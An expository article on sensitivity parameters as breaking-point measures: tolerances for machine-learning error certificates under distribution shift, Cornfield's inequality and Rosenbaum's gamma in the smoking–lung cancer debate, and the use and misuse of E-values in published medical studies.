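# Causal-inference sensitivity parameters as tolerance measures for machine-learning certificates

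## What a certificate assumes, and two ways to report the assumption

In machine learning, a certificate is a statistical guarantee about a model, such as "error at most 5% with 95% confidence". It is based on a sample of test cases, and it applies to the cases the model will meet in use only if those resemble the test cases. Nobody can tell from the test data whether they do. Statisticians who study cause and effect have faced the same difficulty since at least the 1950s, because their conclusions usually depend on no important variable being missing from the records. They use sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly that assumption would have to fail before the conclusion fails, and they call the number that measures the failure a sensitivity parameter. Researchers have since applied the method to prediction. Its usefulness depends on the reader, who still has to decide whether a failure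 of that size is likely.

### A certificate from 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that reads a patient's record and predicts whether the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff pick 1,000 past patients at random, run the classifier on their records and find 38 wrong predictions. If the true error rate were 5%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain 38 or fewer errors less than one time in twenty, so the hospital can certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. This calculation, known in its exact form as the Clopper-Pearson bound, needs no assumption about how the classifier works or which patients it tends to get wrong. It also works when no errors turn up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computes that if a language model gives no harmful answers to 520 roughly independent test prompts,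 its harm rate on such prompts is at most 0.57%, again with 95% confidence.

All of this concerns the test distribution, meaning the population that supplied the 1,000 cases. The deployment distribution is the population the classifier will be used on next year, or in another city. Kaur gives a short argument for why the error rate on the first does not bound the error rate on the second. Suppose the classifier gets one kind of case wrong and all others right. If that kind is vanishingly rare in the test distribution but makes up nearly all of deployment, the test will show almost no errors, and the deployed classifier will fail almost every time.

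That construction is extreme, but real gaps exist. When Kaur compared two public collections of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how close the test prompts come to real attacks. Another example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, recount that the vendor reported an AUC of 0.73, while outside researchers found 0.63 on data from Michigan Medicine. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so random ranking would score 0.5. A follow-up analysis suggested that hospitals differ in how sepsis presents and in what other illnesses their patients have.

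### Two kinds of shift

The mix of patients can change between test and deployment. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test patients were 65 or older, and the classifier got 22 of them wrong (11%). It got 16 of the 800 younger patients wrong (2%). At a second hospital, 60% of patients are 65 or older, so an older patient is three times as likely to appear there as in the test data, and a younger one half as likely. The numbers 3 and 0.5 are density ratios, which measure how likely a given case is in deployment relative to the test data. Weighting the test errors by these ratios gives an estimated error of 7.4% at the second hospital, above the certified 5%.

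This is a covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs. A conditional shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs for a given input. Suppose the two hospitals have identical age mixes, and the classifier predicts no sepsis for patients with one particular record. If 10% of these patients develop sepsis at the first hospital and 20% at the second, the classifier's error rate on them doubles, even though the records look the same at both hospitals. The density ratio is 2 for this record with sepsis and 0.89 for this record without sepsis.

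In general the density ratio for a case with input x and outcome y is a product of the two kinds of change. With p for the test distribution and q for deployment,

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times \frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The second hospital can estimate the first factor before it switches the classifier on, because that requires only patient records. Estimating the second factor requires outcomes. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that common practice is to assume there is no conditional shift and correct only for the covariate shift. It also argues that the observable covariate shift helps predict the unobserved conditional shift. Such a prediction is useful for forming an expectation but is weaker ground for a guarantee, because a pattern in how past populations differed may not hold for the next one.

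### A fixed radius or a breaking point

A hospital that suspects a shift may still be willing to assume that the shift is limited. It then works with an ambiguity set, the collection of deployment distributions that the guarantee allows for. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a common construction that starts from a reference distribution and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. As the radius shrinks to zero, the set shrinks to the reference distribution alone.

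One simple set contains every deployment distribution whose density ratios all lie between 1/r and r, where r is the radius. At radius 1 it contains only the test distribution. At radius 2, no kind of case may be more than twice as common as in the test data, or less than half as common. The hospital with the older patients, whose ratios are 3 and 0.5, falls outside radius 2 and just inside radius 3. Other distances measure the same shift on different scales. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment cases, is 0.38 for this hospital.

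The first way to report the assumption is to fix a radius in advance and give the worst result within it. Under a cap of r, errors can become at most r times as common, so at radius 1.5 the certified 5% error rate can rise to 7.5%. But someone has to choose the radius, and Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) count finding a plausible magnitude among the biggest challenges in using such measures (*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*).

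Their alternative is to fix the level of failure and solve for the radius. Say the hospital could not accept an error of 10%. The smallest radius at which some distribution in the set reaches 10% is the tolerance, or tipping point, written Γ*. Here it is 2, since twice 5% is 10%. Namkoong and colleagues write the same idea with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for a cost R and a threshold y:

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \}.$$

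One way to report the assumption is to give the distance from the test distribution P to the nearest distribution Q under which the average cost reaches y. The argument for this is that analysts and engineers can more easily name an error or a financial loss they could tolerate than a divergence they expect. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about classifiers, where the threshold can be an acceptable error rate.

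*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that "objectives and constraints swap roles" in this exchange. Operations researchers do something similar in robust satisficing, where the planner supplies a target cost instead of a radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) analyses this approach. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to physical designs and searches for the one that stays above a performance threshold under the largest disturbance.

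If the sets are nested, so that every distribution allowed at one radius is also allowed at any larger one, the claim "error below 10%" holds at radius r exactly when r is below the tolerance Γ*. When r is below Γ*, no distribution in the set reaches 10%, since otherwise the tolerance would be smaller. When r is at or above Γ*, the set includes the distribution that reached 10% at Γ*, so the claim fails. (In some models the worst case approaches 10% at Γ* without reaching it, which affects only the boundary value r = Γ*.) A reader who expects ratios no greater than 1.5 can therefore rely on the hospital's claim, while one who fears a ratio of 3 cannot, and neither has to agree with the hospital on a radius beforehand.

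"Fails" here means that the guarantee no longer covers every distribution in the set, not that the actual error is 10%. The hospital with the older patients lies beyond the tolerance of 2, yet its estimated error was 7.4%. The worst case at radius 3 puts the extra weight on exactly the patients the classifier gets wrong, while a change in age mix concentrates much less on those patients.

Repeated statistical tests usually need a correction. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* that, in their setting, nesting removes this need when one certificate is checked against many radii. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose the true deployment distribution is at radius 1.7. A reader is misled only if the reported tolerance is above 1.7 and the error in deployment has reached 10%. In that case the bound computed for radius 1.7 was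 itself wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time at 95% confidence.

The tolerance for a single threshold does not determine the worst case at a given radius. For example, one scheduling program might delay one patient in 20 by 150 minutes, while another delays half of all patients by 20 minutes. Both have a tolerance of 2 for the claim "average delay under 15 minutes", but at radius 1.5 the worst average is 11.25 minutes for the first program and 13.3 for the second. Under the first, delayed patients can become 1.5 times as common; under the second, undelayed patients can fall only from half of all patients to a third. Someone who wants these worst-case figures needs the whole curve of worst case against radius, or equivalently the tolerance at every threshold. Someone who knows hospitals must still judge whether a factor of 2 is a large difference between two of them, because neither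 the curve nor a single tolerance shows this.

### The missing comparison

The same issue arises in causal inference through confounding. Jin and colleagues imagine a hospital where doctors give a drug only to patients in critical condition, and nobody records the condition. Suppose critical patients would live 2 months without the drug, other patients would live 12, and the drug adds a month for anyone who takes it. The records would show treated patients living 3 months and untreated patients living 12, so the drug appears to shorten lives even though it would extend every patient's life. The patient's condition on admission is an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

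Assuming there is no hidden confounder means assuming that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded traits would have fared alike under the same treatment. Predicting how the untreated patients would have done on the drug is then an ordinary covariate-shift problem. The treated patients serve as the test data and the untreated patients as the deployment data. Their traits may differ, but the outcome on the drug given those traits is the same. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, used this connection to covariate shift to build prediction intervals, and *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) explains it. If there is a hidden confounder, the outcome given the traits can differ too, which is a conditional shift. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore split confounding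 into a covariate shift that the analyst can estimate and a conditional shift that the analyst can only bound by assumption.

Testing for a hidden confounder would require knowing how long people who never took the drug would have survived on it. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, call the assumption of no hidden confounder "fundamentally untestable with observed data", and *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) treats it as the counterpart of assuming that data are missing at random. Testing for a conditional shift would require the outcomes of deployment patients, which the hospital does not have when it decides whether to deploy. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, give this reason for calling the assumption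 of no conditional shift untestable. They contrast it with a second requirement, that every kind of patient in the new population could also have appeared in the old one, which an analyst can in principle check from the records.

Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even complete knowledge of the test distribution and the deployment inputs does not determine a model's accuracy in deployment without an assumption about the shift. For example, two hospitals could have identical patient records, with 10% of patients in each having a kind of record for which the classifier predicts no sepsis. If the hospitals differ only in that none of these patients develops sepsis in one and all of them do in the other, the classifier's error rates differ by ten percentage points. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity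 of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, use a construction of this type to study prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of one. A method that sees no deployment labels but must be reliable for every class in both cases has to return needlessly long lists in one of them.

In prediction, one can collect the missing data. Han and colleagues show that an audit of labelled deployment cases is enough to set accurate thresholds for the lists, though halving the permitted error in the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The second hospital could run the classifier silently for a few months, wait for the outcomes and compare, but it would learn only about those months. In causal inference, waiting cannot reveal how an untreated patient would have done on the drug. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so that even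 unrecorded traits cannot influence who is treated. When no one can run such a trial, the comparison remains unavailable.

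## Smoking and lung cancer: Cornfield's inequality and Rosenbaum's gamma

In the 1950s, the evidence on smoking and lung cancer came from people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, because nobody could run a trial that randomly assigned people to decades of smoking. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the British researchers Doll and Hill found in 1950 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, even after adjusting for many recorded traits. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and leading statistician, objected that smoking itself could be harmless if a hidden gene made people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. Fisher could not name the gene, but he had preliminary twin data that Ye and Zhao (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis*, describe as suggesting that smoking is heritable.

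Objections like this sometimes turn out to be right. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators via the Percentile Bootstrap*, give the example of beta carotene, a nutrient found in vegetables. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the data strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who did not. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

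### How common the hidden trait would have to be

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, did not try to show that Fisher's gene was absent. They worked out what it would have to be like. Suppose smoking has no effect and a hidden trait produces the whole association. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with the trait and b the lower risk for people without it. Because smoking has no effect, a and b are the same for smokers and nonsmokers. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers have the trait, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

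$$RR = \frac{p_1 a + (1-p_1)b}{p_0 a + (1-p_0)b}.$$

Subtracting this from p₁/p₀ and simplifying gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} - RR = \frac{b\,(p_1-p_0)}{p_0\,[\,p_0 a + (1-p_0)b\,]} \ge 0.$$

So p₁/p₀ is at least RR, which is Cornfield's inequality. For a risk ratio of 9, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, so at most one nonsmoker in nine can have it.

The inequality holds however strongly the trait affects the disease. Suppose a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, and half of smokers but only a tenth of nonsmokers carry it. The gene is five times as common among smokers, yet their risk is only 3.6 times as high, because some nonsmokers carry the gene and many smokers do not.

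To get from the inequality to a conclusion about smoking, Cornfield and colleagues had to judge which traits exist. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes them on a trait of the required strength: "no such agent has been found or suggested." Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had looked for candidates in a study comparing the psychology of smokers and nonsmokers, which Poole (2010) describes in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*. The "neurotic trait" most strongly linked to smoking was very often feeling like smashing things for no good reason. Of 903 smokers, 18 reported it, compared with 7 of 903 nonsmokers. It was therefore 2.6 times as common among smokers, which is far too little to explain lung cancer ratios of 5, 10 and higher.

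Bad temper could not be dismissed so easily for coronary artery disease, where one large American study put the ratio of smokers' to nonsmokers' death rates at only 1.7. Poole shows that a different version of the inequality would have helped. Subtracting the two groups' risks instead of dividing them gives

$$RD = (a-b)(p_1-p_0) \le p_1-p_0,$$

since a and b are probabilities and cannot differ by more than 1. The share of smokers with the trait must therefore exceed the share of nonsmokers with it by at least the difference in risk. For bad temper the shares differ by 0.012. Over the 44 months of the American study, the risks of dying from coronary disease differed by about 0.013. Bad temper could not have produced that difference even if it had killed everyone who had it. The margin is thin and the counts of 18 and 7 are small, so this is weaker evidence than the lung cancer comparison,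 but the ratio version had excluded nothing at all.

Cornfield and colleagues had started this second derivation but dropped it, saying that it led to no useful conclusion. They preferred ratios partly because of another critic, Joseph Berkson, who thought it incredible that smoking should cause so many diseases. Smoking appeared to do more harm through coronary disease (363 extra deaths per 100,000 person-years) than through lung cancer (94) when measured by differences, but lung cancer stood out when measured by ratios. Poole conjectures that the neglect of differences delayed agreement on coronary disease, which the US Surgeon General did not unequivocally attribute to smoking until 1979. Even if Poole is wrong, the scale of a sensitivity parameter matters, because a reader with the same data could exclude the same candidate trait on one scale and not on the other.

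The trait must also be strongly linked to the disease. Smokers' risk is at most a and nonsmokers' risk is at least b, so a/b must also be at least RR. Later writers often credited this condition to Cornfield and colleagues, but *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) credits it to Schlesselman. The E-value, now common in medical papers, combines the two requirements in one number.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

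Cornfield's inequality covers only yes-or-no outcomes and ignores chance variation in the observed risk ratio. Zhao and colleagues credit the statistician Paul Rosenbaum and his co-authors with removing both limitations, in work that began in 1987.

Rosenbaum's model uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 75% chance is odds of 3. The model allows two people with the same recorded traits to differ in their odds of receiving the treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If their probabilities of treatment are π₁ and π₂, then

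$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)} \le \Gamma.$$

Here the "treatment" is smoking. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden bias, and people with the same records are equally likely to smoke. At Γ = 2, one of them might have a 50% chance of smoking and the other a 67% chance. The model places no limit on how strongly the hidden trait affects the outcome. (The marginal sensitivity model, a close relative, compares a person's odds with the overall odds among people who share the same recorded traits, not with another individual's.)

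The effect of Γ is easiest to see in matched pairs. The two people in a pair have the same recorded traits, and exactly one of them smokes. If their odds of smoking are o₁ and o₂, the probability that the first person is the smoker is o₁/(o₁ + o₂). This is one half when the odds are equal. A hidden trait can make the odds differ, and if either person's odds can be up to Γ times the other's, the probability can be anywhere from 1/(1+Γ) to Γ/(1+Γ).

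### Hammond's 122 pairs

Hammond, another of Cornfield's co-authors, carried out a study that Rosenbaum later used to illustrate the method. It contained 36,975 pairs, each matching a heavy smoker with a nonsmoker who had similar recorded traits. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker.

The test starts from the hypothesis that smoking had no effect on anyone. If so, the person who died in each of the 122 pairs would have died whichever of the two had smoked. With no hidden bias, that person was equally likely to be the smoker or the nonsmoker, so about 61 of the deaths should be smokers'. The chance of 110 or more is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if smoking has no effect.

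Now suppose there is a hidden bias of at most Γ. The bias does the most to explain the data if, in every one of the 122 pairs, the person who was going to die had the higher odds of smoking, by the full factor Γ. Each death then falls on the smoker with probability Γ/(1+Γ), and the largest possible p-value is

$$p_{\max}(\Gamma) = \sum_{k=110}^{122} \binom{122}{k} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{122-k}.$$

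| Γ | Highest chance that the smoker is the one who dies | Smokers' deaths expected, out of 122 | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 61 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 2 | 67% | 81 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 75% | 92 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 80% | 98 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 83% | 102 | 0.023 |
| 5.47 | 85% | 103 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 86% | 105 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 88% | 107 | 0.230 |

The worst-case p-value reaches the conventional limit of 0.05 at Γ of about 5.47, which is the tolerance Γ* for the conclusion that smoking caused some of the deaths. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, gives the value as 6, the first whole number at which the result is no longer significant. He contrasts this result with that of a study of coffee and heart attacks, which a bias of only 1.3 could explain.

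As with the hospital's certificate, a bias larger than the tolerance would not make the conclusion false. The tolerance also does not measure how many people smoking killed, because the hypothesis being tested is that smoking killed nobody.

### Splitting gamma in two

It may be hard to judge whether a Γ of 5.47 is large. The worst case is a trait that identifies the person who will die in all 122 pairs, and a real gene would predict lung cancer far less well. A technique called amplification expresses the same Γ as a combination of two weaker effects, one on smoking and one on the disease.

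Suppose one member of a pair carries the hidden trait and the other does not. The trait multiplies the odds that the carrier is the smoker by Λ, and the odds that the carrier is the one who dies by Δ. If smoking has no effect, the smoker dies either because the carrier both smokes and dies, or because the other person does both. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta} + \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\Delta} = \frac{\Lambda\Delta+1}{(1+\Lambda)(1+\Delta)}.$$

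Converting this probability to odds gives Γ:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta+1}{\Lambda+\Delta}.$$

For example, a trait that multiplies the odds of smoking by 9 and the odds of dying by 11 corresponds to Γ = 100/20 = 5, as does one that multiplies them by 6 and 29. Hammond's result would still be significant with either trait. A trait that multiplies both odds by the same factor would need a factor of about 10.8 to reach the tolerance of 5.47.

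Both Λ and Δ must be larger than Γ, which matches the two requirements on the hidden trait in Cornfield's setting. If Δ is very large, so that the trait predicts the death almost perfectly, Γ nearly equals Λ, which is the worst case in the original test.

Amplification doesn't change the p-values, but it makes them easier to compare with things people know. A gene that multiplied the odds of both smoking and lung cancer by 5 would correspond to a Γ of only 2.6, well short of the tolerance of 5.47. The worst-case p-value at that Γ is still far below 0.001. For the coffee study, a trait that slightly more than doubled both odds would be enough to overturn the result, and it is not hard to think of habits that might do so. Ye and Zhao point out that a gene with so large an effect on smoking and lung cancer is unlikely, given what is known about the effects of genes on other common diseases.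 They add that the analysis strengthens the case against smoking without proving it. Both examples were fairly easy to judge because the tolerances were extreme, whereas a tolerance of 2 or 3 would have left much more room for argument.

### What the tolerance depends on besides the bias

Ye and Zhao call the tolerance the sensitivity value and compare it to a p-value, because both are random quantities calculated from the data. The tolerance therefore depends on the size of the study, even if the effect of smoking and the hidden traits of smokers stay the same. If Hammond had found nearly the same proportion in a tenth as many pairs, with 11 of 12 deaths among smokers, the tolerance would have been 1.95. With ten times as many pairs, and 1,100 of 1,220 deaths among smokers, it would have been about 7.8.

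The hospital's tolerance of 2 for its sepsis classifier behaves the same way. With a far larger test sample and the same observed error, the certified rate would fall from 5% towards 3.8% and the tolerance would rise towards 2.6, even though the difference between this hospital and the next would be the same.

More data raises the tolerance only up to a limit. In Hammond's case the limit is 110/12, or about 9.2, because at that Γ the loaded coin exactly matches the observed proportion of smokers' deaths. Rosenbaum calls such a limit the design sensitivity. He calculates it by assuming that the treatment has a real effect of a stated size and that there is no hidden bias, and then finding the Γ that the test could withstand in an infinitely large sample. As the sample grows, the chance that the result stays significant in the worst case approaches 100% for any Γ below the design sensitivity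 and zero for any Γ above it.

The design of the study can change this limit. In one of Rosenbaum's examples, each treated person receives one of three doses and is matched with three untreated people, and the effect grows with the dose. The design sensitivity is 2.82 if the researchers measure a single outcome, and 3.48 if they add up three related outcomes that the treatment affects equally. The noise in the three outcomes partly cancels, so the effect is clearer and only a larger bias could imitate it.

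The choice of test can matter even more. Suppose the differences in outcome between treated and untreated members of the pairs follow a bell curve, with an average of 0.75 standard deviations in favour of the treatment. The treated person does better in 77% of pairs, so a test that counts these pairs has a design sensitivity of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.4. A second test counts only the pairs whose members differ by more than one standard deviation. The treated person does better in 91% of those, which gives a design sensitivity of 10. The second test discards more than half of the pairs, but with 500 pairs to start from, its tolerance would typically be above 6, compared with about 2.9 for the first.

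Small differences are nearly equally likely to favour either side, so including them dilutes the evidence and makes it easier for a modest bias to explain the result. When there is no bias, the dilution does little harm, and the extra pairs are usually worth including. A test that suits a randomised trial can therefore be a poor choice for a sensitivity analysis. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) reports a simulation with 500 pairs and a similar effect, in which the widely used Wilcoxon test had a 2% chance of remaining significant under the bias considered, compared with 87% for the paper's new test.

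Which test withstands the most bias depends on the noise. When a few pairs have very large differences, a test that limits their influence may withstand more. On data about military service and later cigarette smoking, an ordinary t-test loses significance between Γ = 1.2 and 1.3, and a test that trims the extreme differences loses it between 1.4 and 1.5. The analyst cannot try many tests and report the highest tolerance, because running more tests makes it more likely that one is significant by chance. The adaptive test runs two tests and makes each one stricter to compensate. In large samples it withstands as much bias as the better of the two.

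Rosenbaum (2012), in *Testing one hypothesis twice in observational studies*, points out that the reported sensitivity depends on the method of analysis as well as on the process that produced the data. If one valid test loses significance at Γ = 2.9 and another, chosen in advance, stays significant until Γ = 6, a bias of 4 cannot plausibly explain the data, though the first result alone would suggest that it could. A low Γ* is a reason to distrust a conclusion only if a better test would not have raised it, and a reader cannot check this from the number alone.

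## E-values in published medical studies

A reader can calculate an E-value from a published risk ratio with a pocket calculator, but needs the study's data to recalculate Rosenbaum's tolerance. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value to medical researchers and proposed that every observational study of cause and effect report it or some other sensitivity analysis. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) counted 1,431 citations of the 2017 article by September 2021. So many E-values are now in print that we can check how researchers judge a breaking point after calculating it.

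### From two ratios to one number

Suppose, as Cornfield did for smoking, that a hidden trait produces the whole association. The trait is s times as common among treated people as among untreated people, and it multiplies the risk of the outcome by t. If a share p of treated people have the trait, the share among untreated people is p/s, and the risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{1 + p(t-1)}{1 + p(t-1)/s}.$$

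For given s and t this rises with p, so it is largest when every treated person has the trait. Setting p = 1 gives the bounding factor:

$$B = \frac{st}{s+t-1}.$$

Ding and VanderWeele proved in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the same limit holds when the treatment has an effect, and when the hidden trait has many levels or combines several traits. In the general case, s is found by dividing each level's frequency among treated people by its frequency among untreated people and taking the largest result. The outcome ratio t is the risk at the riskiest level divided by the risk at the safest, in whichever treatment group makes the ratio larger. Both ratios compare people with the same recorded traits. Hidden confounding of this strength can inflate a risk ratio by at most a factor of B, so dividing the observed ratio by B gives a lower limit for the true one.

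VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a Brazilian study of infant deaths by Victora and colleagues. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of such a death by 4 and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula, B would be 8/5, or 1.6. The true ratio would still be at least 2.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.4, so smoking would not explain the whole association.

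An analyst who gets to choose the 4 and the 2 can choose values that make the result look safe. VanderWeele and Ding therefore solve for the breaking point instead. They set s and t equal to a common value x and find the x at which B equals the observed ratio:

$$\frac{x^2}{2x-1} = RR \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x^2 - 2\,RR\,x + RR = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

(The equation's other solution is below 1, which s and t cannot be.) This x is the E-value. For the infants it is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or 7.26. A hidden trait could explain the whole association if it was 7.26 times as common among formula-fed infants and multiplied the risk of death by 7.26, but not if both ratios were below 7.26. One ratio can be lower if the other is higher. For example, a trait that was five times as common would have to multiply the risk by about 14. Both ratios must exceed 3.9, which for s is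 Cornfield's inequality again. For smoking and lung cancer, a risk ratio of 9 gives an E-value of 17.5.

The calculation so far ignores chance, so VanderWeele and Ding ask researchers to report a second E-value, calculated from the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1, the ratio that means no effect. For the infants that end is 1.8, and the same formula gives 3.0. If the interval includes 1, the second E-value is 1, because the data are compatible with no effect even without confounding. For a protective treatment, whose risk ratio is below 1, researchers invert the ratio first. They can also calculate an E-value for a true ratio other than 1. For example, reducing 3.9 to a true ratio of 2 would take a B of 1.95, which requires an x of 3.3.

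The second E-value comes with a guarantee much like the one for the hospital's tolerance. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, prove that the following holds in at least 95% of repeated samples: if the true s and t are both below the reported value, the association that remains after adjusting for the hidden trait has the same direction as the observed one. (The lower-case e-value of hypothesis testing is unrelated. Clerico defines it as a number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true.)

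Authors can easily overstate an E-value by computing it directly from an odds ratio, because odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when the outcome is common. A study of children whose mothers stopped breastfeeding before six months found an odds ratio of 1.47 for being overweight at 20. Using 1.47 directly would give an E-value of 2.3. VanderWeele and Ding first take the square root, which approximates the risk ratio for common outcomes, and get 1.7.

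### What counts as large

VanderWeele and Ding propose no cut-off for E-values. They remark that variables that double or triple a risk are not particularly common in biomedical research, and that variables linked so strongly to both treatment and outcome are probably rarer still. How to interpret an E-value also depends on which variables the study adjusted for. Suppose two infant-feeding studies both have an E-value of 2.5, but one adjusted for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, while the other recorded only whether the mother had been to college. The first result is safer, because to explain it away, a hidden trait would need ratios of 2.5 even after adjustment for all five variables.

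How reassuring an E-value is also depends on the outcome. Several known factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or ten, whereas few factors double the risk of death from all causes. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore consider an E-value of 2 more reassuring in a study of all deaths than in a study of suicide.

E-values can also rank studies differently from p-values. In one analysis, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.91 and a p-value below 0.001. In another, women who breastfed for six to twelve months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.8 and a p-value of 0.006. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, but its E-values are lower, at 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the interval's upper limit, compared with 3.4 and 1.8 for ovarian cancer. VanderWeele and Ding consider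 a hidden trait with ratios of 1.4 quite plausible and conclude that the case for causation is arguably stronger for ovarian cancer. They mention that the ovarian cancer study did not adjust for socioeconomic status, which weakens the comparison by their own reasoning about recorded variables.

Rosenbaum's Γ compares odds, while E-values compare probabilities, so the two are not interchangeable. VanderWeele and colleagues give the example of a trait that raises the chance of treatment from 30% to 70%. The odds differ by a factor of 5.4, roughly the tolerance of Hammond's smoking study, but the probabilities differ by a factor of only 2.3. Someone who read Hammond's tolerance as a ratio of probabilities would overestimate the result's robustness.

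### What authors concluded from their E-values

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, searched for every paper published up to the end of 2018 that cited at least one of the two founding articles and calculated E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values in total. They also looked in the same journal issues for papers without E-values, which gave 69 matched pairs.

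Only 14 of the 87 papers concluded that hidden confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and 7 of those 14 named a possible confounder. 19 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounding expected in their field. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) reports from the same review that 34 papers named a specific variable they had not accounted for, and 33 gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit.

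| Authors' view of confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

The E-values that authors found reassuring were slightly smaller than the others, though they should have been larger if authors had relied on size. An E-value of 1.82 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.25, or 0.80 for a protective treatment. The leukaemia result that VanderWeele and Ding considered weak had the same risk ratio of 0.80. A study with thorough adjustment can reasonably rely on a lower E-value, but most of the papers made no comparison that would support doing so.

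The E-values for the confidence limits look a little better, with a median of 1.49 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely. VanderWeele and Mathur find this difference encouraging, though nobody tested it formally. They are troubled that at least a quarter of the studies in the "unlikely" group had an E-value of 1 for the limit, meaning that the result was compatible with no effect even before accounting for confounding.

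Among the 69 comparison papers, 52 did not mention unmeasured confounding, so calculating an E-value at least made authors raise the subject. But in 44 of the 69 papers with E-values, authors judged that confounding was unlikely to affect their conclusions, although effect sizes were similar in the two groups of papers. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that authors report E-values mainly when the values are large. The E-values in the review were somewhat higher than those another team calculated across whole fields, whether or not the original papers had reported any.

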